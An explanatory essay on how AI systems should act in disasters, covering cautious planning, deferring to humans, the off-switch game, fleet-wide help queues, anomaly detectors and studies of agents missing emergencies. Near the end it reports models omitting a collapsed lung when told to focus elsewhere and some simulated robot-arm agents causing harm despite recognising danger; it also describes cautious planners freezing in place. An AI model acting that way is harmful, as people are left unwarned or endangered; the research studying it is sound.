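A robot that maximizes expected reward takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with the mean weights, which discards the uncertainty. Their robot instead draws a set of weights from the posterior and picks the trip with the highest worst-case reward across them, so it takes the detour.

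In their simulations, the training maps had only dirt and grass, but lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, cautious planning reliably kept it off the lava. In another test, two sensors had agreed about every terrain during training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized. If speed data and a closure feed had agreed on ordinary days, a router built this way would treat a street as risky when the speed data rated it as fast but the closure feed did not list it as open.

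### What caution requires

The method works only if the features change when the conditions do. Google's learned router had no feature that a fire would change, so a street beside a fire would look like thousands of familiar streets, and the posterior would show little uncertainty about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a version of this problem by removing the terrain labels. When the robot's reward used 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground, it did almost as well as before. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted each patch into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as the target. A map that reduces a smoky street to "residential, 12 minutes" similarly leaves out the smoke.

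A cautious system also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it would avoid lava. In an evacuation, police sometimes reverse the inbound lanes of a highway so that everyone can drive out. A cautious route planner with no record of lane reversals would keep its users off those lanes.

When every option is unfamiliar, worst-case planning can even pick the most dangerous one. Suppose the highway takes 35 minutes, 20 of them in thin smoke, and the street takes 12 minutes, 2 of them beside flames. If smoke and flames are both new to the planner, it may assume the same worst case of −10 a minute for each, on top of −1 for every minute of travel. The highway then scores −235 and the street −32, so the planner chooses the street with the flames. Only prior knowledge that flames are worse than thin smoke would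 correct this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, requires only a prior over the true rewards and a feasible way to approximate the posterior. But for anything the designer never considered, the posterior is the same as the prior, so somebody still has to think about fires in advance.

Finally, caution can stop a system from acting when it needs to. A worst-case planner must measure gains and losses against a reference point. In one version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of the starting position to zero under every candidate reward. The robot then tends to stay where it is when its estimates vary widely. This is sensible on a lawn, but staying in a burning suburb is among the worst choices, even though in the calculation it is the only option without risk. Using the average features of the training trips as the reference point worked best in their comparison.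 They suspect this was because the test maps usually still had a familiar-looking way through, which an evacuee may not have.

### When to hand over a decision

An agent that can't rank its options can pass the choice to someone else. The oldest rule for this comes from C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should refuse to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a refusal. If the classifier's best answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so it should refuse whenever 1 − p is at least c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2. The classifier then answers only when p is above 80 percent, so it makes the same decision at 88 percent as at 96.

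*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for refusing vary from case to case, and in a disaster it varies a great deal. Suppose a driverless car reaches a dark intersection, where a mistake in crossing would be as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay. If a remote assistant answers in 1 minute, the car should ask for help when its chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 1,000. If a blackout stretches the wait to 34 minutes, the threshold rises to 34 in 1,000. With the same 2 percent chance of a mistake, the car would ask on an ordinary day but cross without asking during the blackout.

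Chow's rule correctly picks the better of the two options it compares. Driving on loses 20 minutes on average (2 percent of 1,000), which is less than the 34 lost by waiting. But a five-minute detour around the intersection might be better than either, and the rule does not include that option.

The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the rule is optimal only when the system knows these probabilities exactly, which is impossible in practice. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues had small language models answer medical exam questions 20 times each and used the agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. When all 20 answers agreed, one model was right 79 percent of the time and a smaller one 68 percent. With a refusal penalty of 0.25, the smaller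 model should have refused even the questions on which its answers were unanimous. The models were this overconfident even on ordinary questions. A router that mistakes an evacuated street for a quiet one may be just as confident and therefore not ask for guidance.

Low confidence is a reason for a system to ask for help only if the helper would do better. Researchers on learning to defer, beginning with Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, therefore train the model and the rule for handing over together, using examples of what human experts decided. Suppose driving software is right 90 percent of the time at clear intersections and 60 percent in smoke, while a remote assistant is right 95 and 65 percent of the time. A threshold of 80 percent confidence would send every smoky case to the assistant, but the assistant is 5 points better in both conditions. If assistants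 can take only some requests, the software's low confidence is a poor guide to which ones they should get.

The training examples come mostly from ordinary days. In a disaster, both the human and the software may perform differently, so the comparison between them can change. A human assistant who is very good at reading a confusing construction site may see nothing through a camera obscured by smoke.

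### Whether the human knows more

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that gives a precise condition for handing a decision to a human. A robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether the action would help, and the model sets the value of being off at 0.

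Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 60 percent and −20 with probability 40 percent. Acting at once is worth −2 on average. Waiting for a human who knows the true value is worth +6 on average, because the human allows the action only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational and knows the action's value, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

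The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The first term multiplies the variance of the robot's estimate, σ², by a measure of how closely the human's permission tracks the action's real value. The second multiplies the size of the robot's average estimate, |μ|, by the probability that the human overrules its best guess. The robot benefits from deferring when it is very unsure of the action's value and the human is good at telling good actions from bad ones.

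*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the original game's assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In its example, an assistant program has code for deleting some files. Only the human observes which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the program observes which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

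| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the program always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the program runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The best program therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues prove that a program can always defer without loss when the human's information makes its own redundant, and that it never needs to defer when its information makes the human's redundant.

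A blackout falls between those two cases. A car's sensors detect the cyclist in the junction, while staff at the operations centre know that a third of the city has lost power. Garber and colleagues also show that if one side can pass on everything it observes, the other can safely decide alone, so sending news of the blackout to every car could be better than having every car ask a person. But in some of their examples, letting the two sides exchange only a little information makes the best program defer less, so a drop in requests doesn't by itself show that a system has become worse.

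Both versions of the game assume that waiting for the human does no harm. In the first example, waiting is worth 6 more than the next best choice, so the robot should stop asking once the delay would reduce that value by more than 6. The original game also sets the value of being off at 0. This is harmless for a single decision, because one can measure the other outcomes relative to it, but it is misleading if a designer takes the zero to mean that being off is safe wherever the robot is. Garber and colleagues let the value of being off depend on the situation, as it must for a car in front of a fire station.

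### Guarantees for agents that ask for help

Most learning algorithms find out what works by trying everything, which is unacceptable when one mistake can be fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can instead ask a mentor what to do. In each round, the agent faces a situation and either acts or asks. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it tries to maximize the product of all the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Because the payoffs are multiplied, an agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each round has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

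The first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for advice in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where advice about one section doesn't help with the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but over many wrong guesses a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

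The agent's problem becomes solvable under two assumptions. First, the mentor's behaviour must belong to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. Second, similar situations must call for similar actions, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Formally, using the mentor's advice from situation x′ in situation x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some fixed L.

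In the algorithm, a standard learning method proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random, to keep learning. As the number of rounds grows, the gap between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks.

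The share of rounds in which the system asks a question can shrink to zero very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power (4n+1)/(4n+2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is about 100,000 questions when n is 1 and 720,000 when n is 10, and a street scene takes far more than ten numbers to describe.

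*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change what happens to them later. Many earlier guarantees judged an agent only on how well it did from its current state, so an agent that had already ruined everything could still count as a success. The new guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same state and acted independently. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help again shrinks. By the same rough count, a million rounds need about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and 530,000 when n is 10.

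Plaut and colleagues admit that their bounds barely improve on constant asking when n is large, that a mentor may not always be available, and that the method needs something close to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The last limitation is the most serious in a disaster. If a router has only traffic data, an evacuated street is almost identical in that data to the same street early on a Sunday. The distance between the two situations is close to zero, so the router doesn't ask the mentor, and local generalization fails because they call for opposite actions. A feature for smoke or an evacuation order would separate them.

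*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes making an agent pessimistic so that it hands control to a mentor. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a very negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. The mentor takes over when the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2 percent chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger the handover, even if the agent otherwise expects the maximum reward of 1, because 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1.

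Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time. They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent never sets off a given kind of event before a mentor has, provided a short program could recognize that kind of event. But no computer can run the agent exactly, its caution blocks harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones, and it is only as safe as its mentors.

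All these guarantees concern the number of questions asked over a long period, and they assume that the mentor answers immediately. If each of 1,000 cars asks for help once a year, the fleet averages fewer than three requests a day, and one assistant could handle them. But a blackout is new to every car at the same time, so if the cars correctly recognize it and ask for help, all 1,000 requests arrive at once.

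### When every car asks at once

Suppose 1,000 cars share 25 helpers, and each request takes a helper one minute. On an ordinary day, a car needs help about once per hour of driving. The fleet then makes about 16 requests a minute, and the helpers can handle 25, so cars rarely wait.

Then the power fails, and each car needs help after every six minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would make 167 requests a minute, but each car stops while it waits for an answer. The backlog grows until the cars still driving make only as many requests as the helpers can answer.

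That balance is easy to find. With every helper busy, the fleet gets 25 answers a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets one every 40 minutes. It spends 6 of those minutes driving and the other 34 waiting, including the minute of help. At any moment 34/40 of the fleet, or 850 cars, is standing still. The 150 moving cars make 25 requests a minute, which is exactly what the helpers can handle. In general,

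wait = (cars × minutes per answer ÷ helpers) − minutes of driving between requests

The helpers can keep up as long as cars need help less than once every 39 minutes of driving, but if cars need help more often, the queue keeps growing. When requests come at random times, half the fleet is standing still after about five and a half minutes, and almost 700 cars are after ten. If a manager takes half an hour to call in more staff, the fleet will have stopped by then.

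| Change | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 minutes | 850 |
| Twice as many helpers | 14 minutes | 700 |
| Half as many questions | 28 minutes | 700 |
| Both of these | 8 minutes | 400 |
| Urgent requests first | 34 minutes | 850 |
| Each answer frees five cars | 2 minutes | 250 |

Doubling the number of helpers frees only 150 cars, because the freed cars drive for six minutes and then request help again. To end the backlog, the company would need at least 143 helpers, almost six times as many as on an ordinary day, and most of them would be idle until the next blackout.

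**Triage** leaves the total wait unchanged but can prevent the worst harm. Some requests are urgent, for example because a car is blocking an ambulance. If a tenth of requests are urgent and go to the front, they wait only a few seconds, because with 25 helpers taking a minute each, one becomes free every 2.4 seconds on average. The other cars wait almost 38 minutes instead of 34. Identifying the urgent requests is the hard part, since a car may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance.

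**Answers that cover many cars** are the most powerful remedy in the table. If one answer serves six cars, the backlog disappears without any new staff. The cars' questions are so alike that a helper who has established that one intersection is dark can tell every car nearby. Waymo's regional blackout mark, introduced after the San Francisco blackout, is the extreme case. The drawback is that a wrong regional message can send hundreds of cars into danger together, whereas wrongly clearing one car endangers only one intersection.

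**Fewer questions** means that cars decide more for themselves. To end the backlog this way, they would have to drop about 85 percent of their requests. Which ones they should drop is the problem that Saketos and colleagues address. In their model, software answers a stream of questions and can send any of them to a queue of experts. The best rule is to ask whenever the software's accuracy on that kind of question is below

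1 − (marginal cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

The marginal cost includes the expert's time and the extra waiting that this request imposes on later ones. It rises as the queue grows, so the longer the queue, the harder a question should be before the software asks for help. In most of the experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. With these penalties, if experts always answered at once, the software should ask whenever its accuracy was below 75 percent. At the slower rate in those experiments, the threshold was never above about 69 percent, and a longer queue lowered it further. Rules that ignored the queue generally did much worse than the new algorithm when experts were slow.

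The model has two weaknesses when applied to a disaster. It assumes that the mix of easy and hard questions stays constant, with no sudden burst of hard ones. It also requires the software to use its own answer when the queue is full, and in a blackout the queue fills just when those answers are least reliable. Saketos and colleagues also point out that their software learns whether it was right only when an expert reviews the case, so if it becomes overconfident and stops asking, it gets no feedback to correct it.

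News feeds have the same bottleneck. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models content moderation in which uncertain posts wait in a queue for a fluctuating number of human reviewers. After an attack, a rumour can finish spreading before a reviewer sees it. Grouping works there too, because one reviewer's decision about an invented name could apply to thousands of posts that repeat the name.

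### Stopping has costs too

Whether stopping is safe depends first on where the car is, though the designers of the stopped cars in this example would call it safe. At the dark intersection, a mistake is as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay. If the chance of a mistake is 5 percent, driving on is as bad, on average, as 50 minutes of delay. Waiting 34 minutes in a parking space delays only the rider, so waiting is better. Waiting 34 minutes in the only open lane, with 20 vehicles behind, delays 21 vehicles for a total of 714 vehicle-minutes, so driving on is far better. If the car blocks the only road out of a burning suburb, people could die, and minutes of delay no longer measure the harm.

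The harm a stopped car does also depends on how many others have stopped. Suppose an ambulance has to travel 20 blocks in a city of 4,000 blocks, with the stopped cars scattered at random. On an ordinary day about 16 cars are stopped, and the ambulance has about an 8 percent chance of meeting at least one. With 850 stopped, the chance is almost 99 percent. One stopped car often leaves room to pass, but on a street with two lanes in each direction, a second car stopping beside the first closes that side of the road. The second car does much more harm than the first, although its software made the same decision for the same reason.

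This is hard to fix inside a single car. A rule that works for one car while the others keep moving fails when the whole fleet follows it, and a car usually can't detect how many others have stopped beyond its own street. The operator can see this, so it could cap the number of cars waiting on any block and direct the rest to parking spaces or out of the area before a queue builds up. A car that parks before requesting help waits just as long, but it doesn't block ambulances while it waits.

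Such a cap needs a working connection, which a disaster may cut, so the car also needs a stored default for each street. On most streets, the default could be to pull over at the next free space. Outside a fire station, or on the only road out of a canyon, it should be to keep moving if the way ahead is clear. Helpers could work out these defaults before a disaster, when they have time to study the map.

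## Experiments on detecting abnormal conditions

A router can plan cautiously, and a car can ask for help, only if the data show that conditions have changed. Engineers can choose among several kinds of detector. Experiments measure each one's sensitivity (the share of abnormal cases that set it off) and false-alarm rate (the share of normal cases that set it off).

### Watching a stream of numbers

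The simplest detectors follow one number over time, such as ride requests in a neighbourhood. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of how far the number exceeds its usual level:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest count, μ is the usual count for that hour, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total never drops below zero, and the alarm goes off when it passes a threshold h. Suppose a neighbourhood usually produces 20 requests every five minutes, with k = 5 and h = 30.

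| Five minutes ending at | Requests | Requests minus 25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | 22 | −3 | 0 |
| 10:10 | 27 | 2 | 2 |
| 10:15 | 21 | −4 | 0 |
| 10:20 | 34 | 9 | 9 |
| 10:25 | 41 | 16 | 25 |
| 10:30 | 46 | 21 | 46 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off 15 minutes after the rise begins. A jump to 60 requests would trigger it within five minutes, while a steady 30 would take 35 minutes. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but slow every detection.

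If CUSUM runs long enough, it will eventually raise a false alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) points out that CUSUM's classical guarantee limits only how soon this happens on average. The paper studies conformal tests, which can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

A conformal test compares each new reading with a stored set of normal ones. If the reading exceeds 900 of 1,000 stored readings, its rank p is 0.9. While nothing has changed, ranks average about one half. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the ranks will run high or low. Each reading multiplies the money by

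1 + κ × (η × (p − ½) − |η| × ε)

The bet η lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when the gambler expects high readings. The charge ε allows for the error from having a limited number of stored readings, and κ keeps the result between 0 and 2. With 1,000 stored readings and 95 percent confidence in them, ε is about 0.043 and κ about 1.84. A gambler who bets the maximum on high readings then gains 66 percent when p is 0.9 and loses 8 percent when p is 0.5. With the same bet, six readings in a row with p at 0.9 turn 1 unit into almost 21.

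When nothing has changed, no bet is favourable, so the gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of going off falsely, however long it runs. There is also a 5 percent chance that the stored readings are misleading, which raises this limit to just under 10 percent.

Disasters usually follow a long quiet period, during which a gambler who keeps betting loses money and then has to win it back. Liu and colleagues avoid this by dividing the starting money among many gamblers, who each start betting at a different time. They tested the method on a stream of photographs, using an image classifier's uncertainty about each one as the reading. The stream switched to heavily corrupted photographs after 8,000 clean ones. With 1,000 stored readings, the new test typically detected the switch after 51 photographs, compared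 with 245 for an earlier conformal test. The new test's false-alarm rate stayed below 5 percent.

Collecting 51 readings takes less than a minute with a camera that takes one picture a second, but over four hours with traffic counts taken every five minutes. The guarantee assumes that normal readings are independent and all come from the same distribution. Traffic counts violate this assumption every rush hour, so an engineer would first have to subtract the usual daily pattern.

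Another test, from *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), has a weaker guarantee. It reuses one fixed reference set without a proof that the false-alarm limit still holds. The paper instead reports false alarms measured on 50 streams in which nothing changed. Even zero false alarms on 50 streams would be consistent with a true rate of almost 6 percent.

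CUSUM and conformal tests both detect change, whether or not it is dangerous. A concert changes the number of ride requests, so the 5 percent limit doesn't cover the alarm it causes. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a conformal method that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful ones. This is closer to what a disaster detector needs, but a concert can change requests as sharply as a siege does.

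### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detectors examine one input at a time. An image classifier converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute a probability for each possible label. Some detectors measure how far the features lie from those of the training pictures. Others treat a low value for the highest label probability as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

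Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measurement shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own labels, so one trained on airplanes, cats and trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When the researchers showed such a classifier dogs, the feature-distance detector ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random picture from the training classes only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

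Model confidence was also poor at detecting unfamiliar pictures. In tests of 14 image models, Li and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that 95 percent of familiar pictures passed. On average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar pictures also passed.

Several popular fixes didn't solve the problem. Training a model to give low-confidence predictions on a set of unusual images reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10 percent. Adding an "other" label helped only with objects similar to the training examples for that label. When those examples were cups and skyscrapers, a model trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice. Similarly, a model whose "emergency" label was trained on fires might miss a flood.

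Results improved slowly as models got larger. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on both the familiar and unfamiliar pictures to find the best that any feature-based detector could do. A real detector couldn't be trained this way because it doesn't have the unfamiliar pictures in advance. Even with the largest model they tested, this classifier had an error of over 5 percent on the hardest comparison.

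On a different set of tests, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) finds a similar gap between detectors that have advance access to the unfamiliar data and realistic ones that don't. It also shows that a flawed test can make a detector look worse than it is. One benchmark mistakenly counted a category from the training data as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised a detector's score from 0.33 to 0.91, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

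Traffic software can have the same weakness, because a program trained only to sort streets into "clear" and "jammed" can do so without learning about smoke.

### Asking whether a scene makes sense

Language models have read about burning buildings and flooded roads, so they can recognize dangers that a robot's own training data omit. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use them in two stages:

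1. A small language model converts a description of each normal scene into a list of numbers, and the robot stores these lists. While the robot works, the same model converts the current scene. If the result is too unlike the most similar stored scenes, the robot treats the scene as an anomaly.
2. A larger model then reasons about whether the anomaly is dangerous and which of several prepared responses to use.

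They tested the first stage in a driving simulator, with scenes based on real failures such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scenes, Mistral text model | 95% | 5% |
| Stored scenes, CLIP image model | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning from the image | 89% | 10% |
| Feature distance in the car's object detector | 40% | 13% |

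The top result somewhat overstates how well the text detectors would work in a real car, because they received correct lists of the objects in each scene, which a car would have to identify itself. The 5 percent false-alarm rate is partly a result of the threshold, which Sinha and colleagues set so that about 5 percent of the stored normal scenes would exceed it.

The image model's low false-alarm rate depended on having stored pictures of the same streets. When its stored pictures came only from other routes, the rate rose to 57 percent because the model flagged unfamiliar but harmless streets. A fleet that expanded into a new suburb could have this problem on its first day there.

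The second stage can dismiss some of these alarms. In written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 chose a safety response for 89 percent of dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of harmless ones. It took about 19 seconds per answer in a timing test, compared with less than a third of a second for the small models. Newer models are more capable, but delay is still a problem.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, built a monitor that evaluates how a car responds to a strange scene. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, receives a video clip with the ending removed and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with the car's actual movement, so it avoids flagging a car that correctly drives past a stop sign pictured on a billboard.

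On 235 computer-generated clips, the method detected 77 percent of wrong actions and raised false alarms on 12 percent of correct ones. When the same model had to judge in one step, it detected 54 percent of wrong actions and raised false alarms on 7 percent of correct ones. In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision, the method caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things. It caught only 19 of 40 failures to react to real hazards, such as driving over a fire hose, though these failures matter most in a disaster.

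That variant also took a median of 47 seconds per clip. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 0.4 miles in that time. The monitor could still warn a fleet's operator about a pattern of mistakes, but it would be too slow to keep the car from reaching the hose.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when disasters are rare. Suppose a city has 5 abnormal hours a year. A detector with 99 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-alarm rate catches 4.95 of them on average. It also goes off in 1 percent of the other 8,755 hours, or about 88. About 95 percent of its 92.5 alarm hours are therefore false.

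A second detector can help a great deal, depending on how the operator combines the two. Suppose the second one monitors emergency calls, with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Abnormal hours caught | False-alarm hours | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 4.95 | 87.6 | 95% |
| Either detector | 5.00 | 174.2 | 97% |
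| Both, with independent errors | 4.46 | 0.9 | 16% |
| Both, with shared errors | 4.46 | 26.3 | 85% |

Requiring both detectors to go off removes 99 percent of the false alarms if their errors are independent, but misses about half an hour more of real trouble each year. The last row shows the result if the second detector also goes off in 30 percent of the first one's false alarms, which could happen if concerts raise both ride requests and emergency calls. This overlap eliminates most of the benefit. Two detectors that use the same traffic data would probably share even more errors.

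*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows that combining detectors can catch more failures but also cause more false alarms. One detector looked for erratic movements, and a vision-language model checked whether the robot was making progress. Together they caught every failure in the test but raised the false alarm rate to 13 percent.

The second signal doesn't have to be precise. Suppose fire-weather warnings cover 200 hours a year and include 4 of the 5 abnormal hours. If the operator acts on the first detector only during those warnings, it catches 3.96 abnormal hours and has 1.96 hours of false alarms, so only a third of its alarms are false. This rule misses any fire that starts when no warning is in effect, so the operator might use a much higher threshold for the rest of the year.

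How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what each one triggers. *RESCUE* (2026) makes this argument for robots and proposes evaluating monitors together with the interventions their alarms trigger. If staff check the news for two minutes for each hour of alarms in the first row, they spend about three hours a year doing so. If each hour of alarms suspends rides for an hour, riders lose 88 ordinary hours of service a year.

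The number of false alarms also grows with the number of places monitored and the frequency of checks. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per check, a company that checks 100 neighbourhoods separately every hour would get about one false alarm an hour, and staff who repeatedly find nothing wrong may stop looking carefully. At the same rate, a car that checks its surroundings every second would get about 36 false alarms an hour.

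### When a disaster looks like good news

Some disasters improve the results a system is optimizing for, so the obvious alarm, one that triggers when those results get worse, would miss them. In the earlier example of a street beside a fire, the predicted trip drops from 12 minutes to 9 as residents flee. A frightening rumour attracts replies, which a news feed may count as success, and a siege raises fares and revenue.

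Out-of-distribution scores don't reliably solve this, because an empty street is unusual only at certain times of day. A detector therefore has to compare the street with its usual state at that hour and treat an unexplained improvement as a warning.

CUSUM can detect drops if the signs are reversed, so that the total grows when the count falls below its usual level. Suppose 20 cars normally pass every five minutes and the number drops to 2. With the same allowance of 5, each reading adds 13 to the total, and the alarm goes off at the third reading, after 15 minutes. The test by Liu and colleagues can bet on unusually low readings as well as high ones.

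However, averaging over a whole city could hide the change, because an evacuation empties some streets and jams others. If half the streets have a rank of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average is 0.5, the same as on a normal day. The test detects a shift only when the average moves far enough from 0.5, so it would miss the evacuation. Watching each street separately would reveal it, but would also cause many more false alarms. It may be better to watch for a particular combination, such as a residential area emptying while the roads out of it fill up.

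Even a correct alarm doesn't explain why a street looks empty. There may be a parade or a school holiday, or the phones that supply the data may have lost their connection. In the last case, the street could be full of cars that the app can't detect. An operator can check for this by seeing whether phones elsewhere in the neighbourhood are still sending data, but finding a fire requires information from outside the traffic data.

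### Official alerts and closure feeds

An evacuation order is much less ambiguous because it names a place and doesn't depend on whether the disaster makes a company's numbers better or worse. Its errors should also be fairly independent of those in traffic data, which makes it a good second signal. But the order helps only if it is issued, reaches the company and applies to what the company does. The incidents described earlier include failures at several of these steps.

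| Outside signal | When it was available | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Road closures, Los Angeles, 2017 | Within an hour or two on a normal day, according to Waze | Staff could not keep up, and nobody sent the evacuation boundary |
| City message to robotaxi companies, San Francisco, 2025 | As firefighters set out | A Waymo was blocking the street 11 minutes later |
| Suspension of work in 12 villages, Taipei, 2025 | Before a test order for coffee | Uber Eats had not told its couriers |
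| Travel ban, New York, 2026 | During the blizzard | The ban exempted food delivery |
| Flash flood warnings, San Antonio, 2026 | On the day of the accident | A robotaxi still drove into a flooded road |

These cases suggest that faster alerts would solve only part of the problem. In San Francisco and Taipei, the information existed in time, but acting on it was difficult. The cases don't show how often official signals fail.

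Learned detection is most useful during the delay before a closure is entered. If entering a closure takes an hour or two, a traffic detector that responds in 15 minutes provides the warning 45 to 105 minutes earlier. A rule that requires both the detector's alarm and the closure would lose this time, because it would always wait for the slower signal. The operator could instead use the early alarm to start a quick check with the fire department, and hold back stronger measures until someone confirms the danger.

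In the first hour of a disaster, the lack of a reported closure is weak evidence that a road is safe, as the fire scene without cones in Las Vegas illustrates. A system that treats the lack of a report as proof that a road is open will make its worst mistakes at the start of a disaster, when the closure feed is furthest behind.

### Whether agents notice emergencies outside their task

Language models increasingly act as agents, which use software tools or control robots to carry out instructions. An agent may be able to recognize an emergency but fail to mention it while working on something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this with 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule, the assigned subject, and an unrelated danger such as a collapsed lung.

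Four models mentioned the danger almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8 to 53 percent of cases when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule. The lowest figures are probably too low, because the automated judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. In a later run where the judges read the full answers, the two weakest models mentioned the danger about 20 percent of the time.

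One could object that the models only did as they were told. Shin replies that people also miss things because of their instructions, as in the well-known experiment in which viewers counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit. The comparison is fair, and for safety it matters little whether the cause is obedience or inattention, because the patient's collapsed lung goes unreported either way.

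Claude Opus 4.8 reported the danger in 96 percent of cases even when the instructions forbade mentioning other findings, while GPT-5 never reported it in its valid answers to the focused request. Shin also tested models on 36 driving scenarios in which the model had to report on the vehicle ahead while another hazard was present. Models omitted fewer of these hazards, perhaps because they were more striking.

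In a small test, a second model with broader instructions reviewed 24 reports that had left out the danger and caught every omission. It also raised false alerts on 3 of 24 harmless cases, although none of these alerts described an acute danger. At that rate, a reviewer that checked a city once an hour would raise about 1,100 false alerts a year.

Shin measured what models report, but an agent may notice a danger and still not stop. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models control of a simulated robot arm in 91 dangerous household scenes. In one, the model was told to close a microwave while a cat was in the way of the door. The study also asked each model separately whether following the instruction would be risky.

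| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 7% | 67% |

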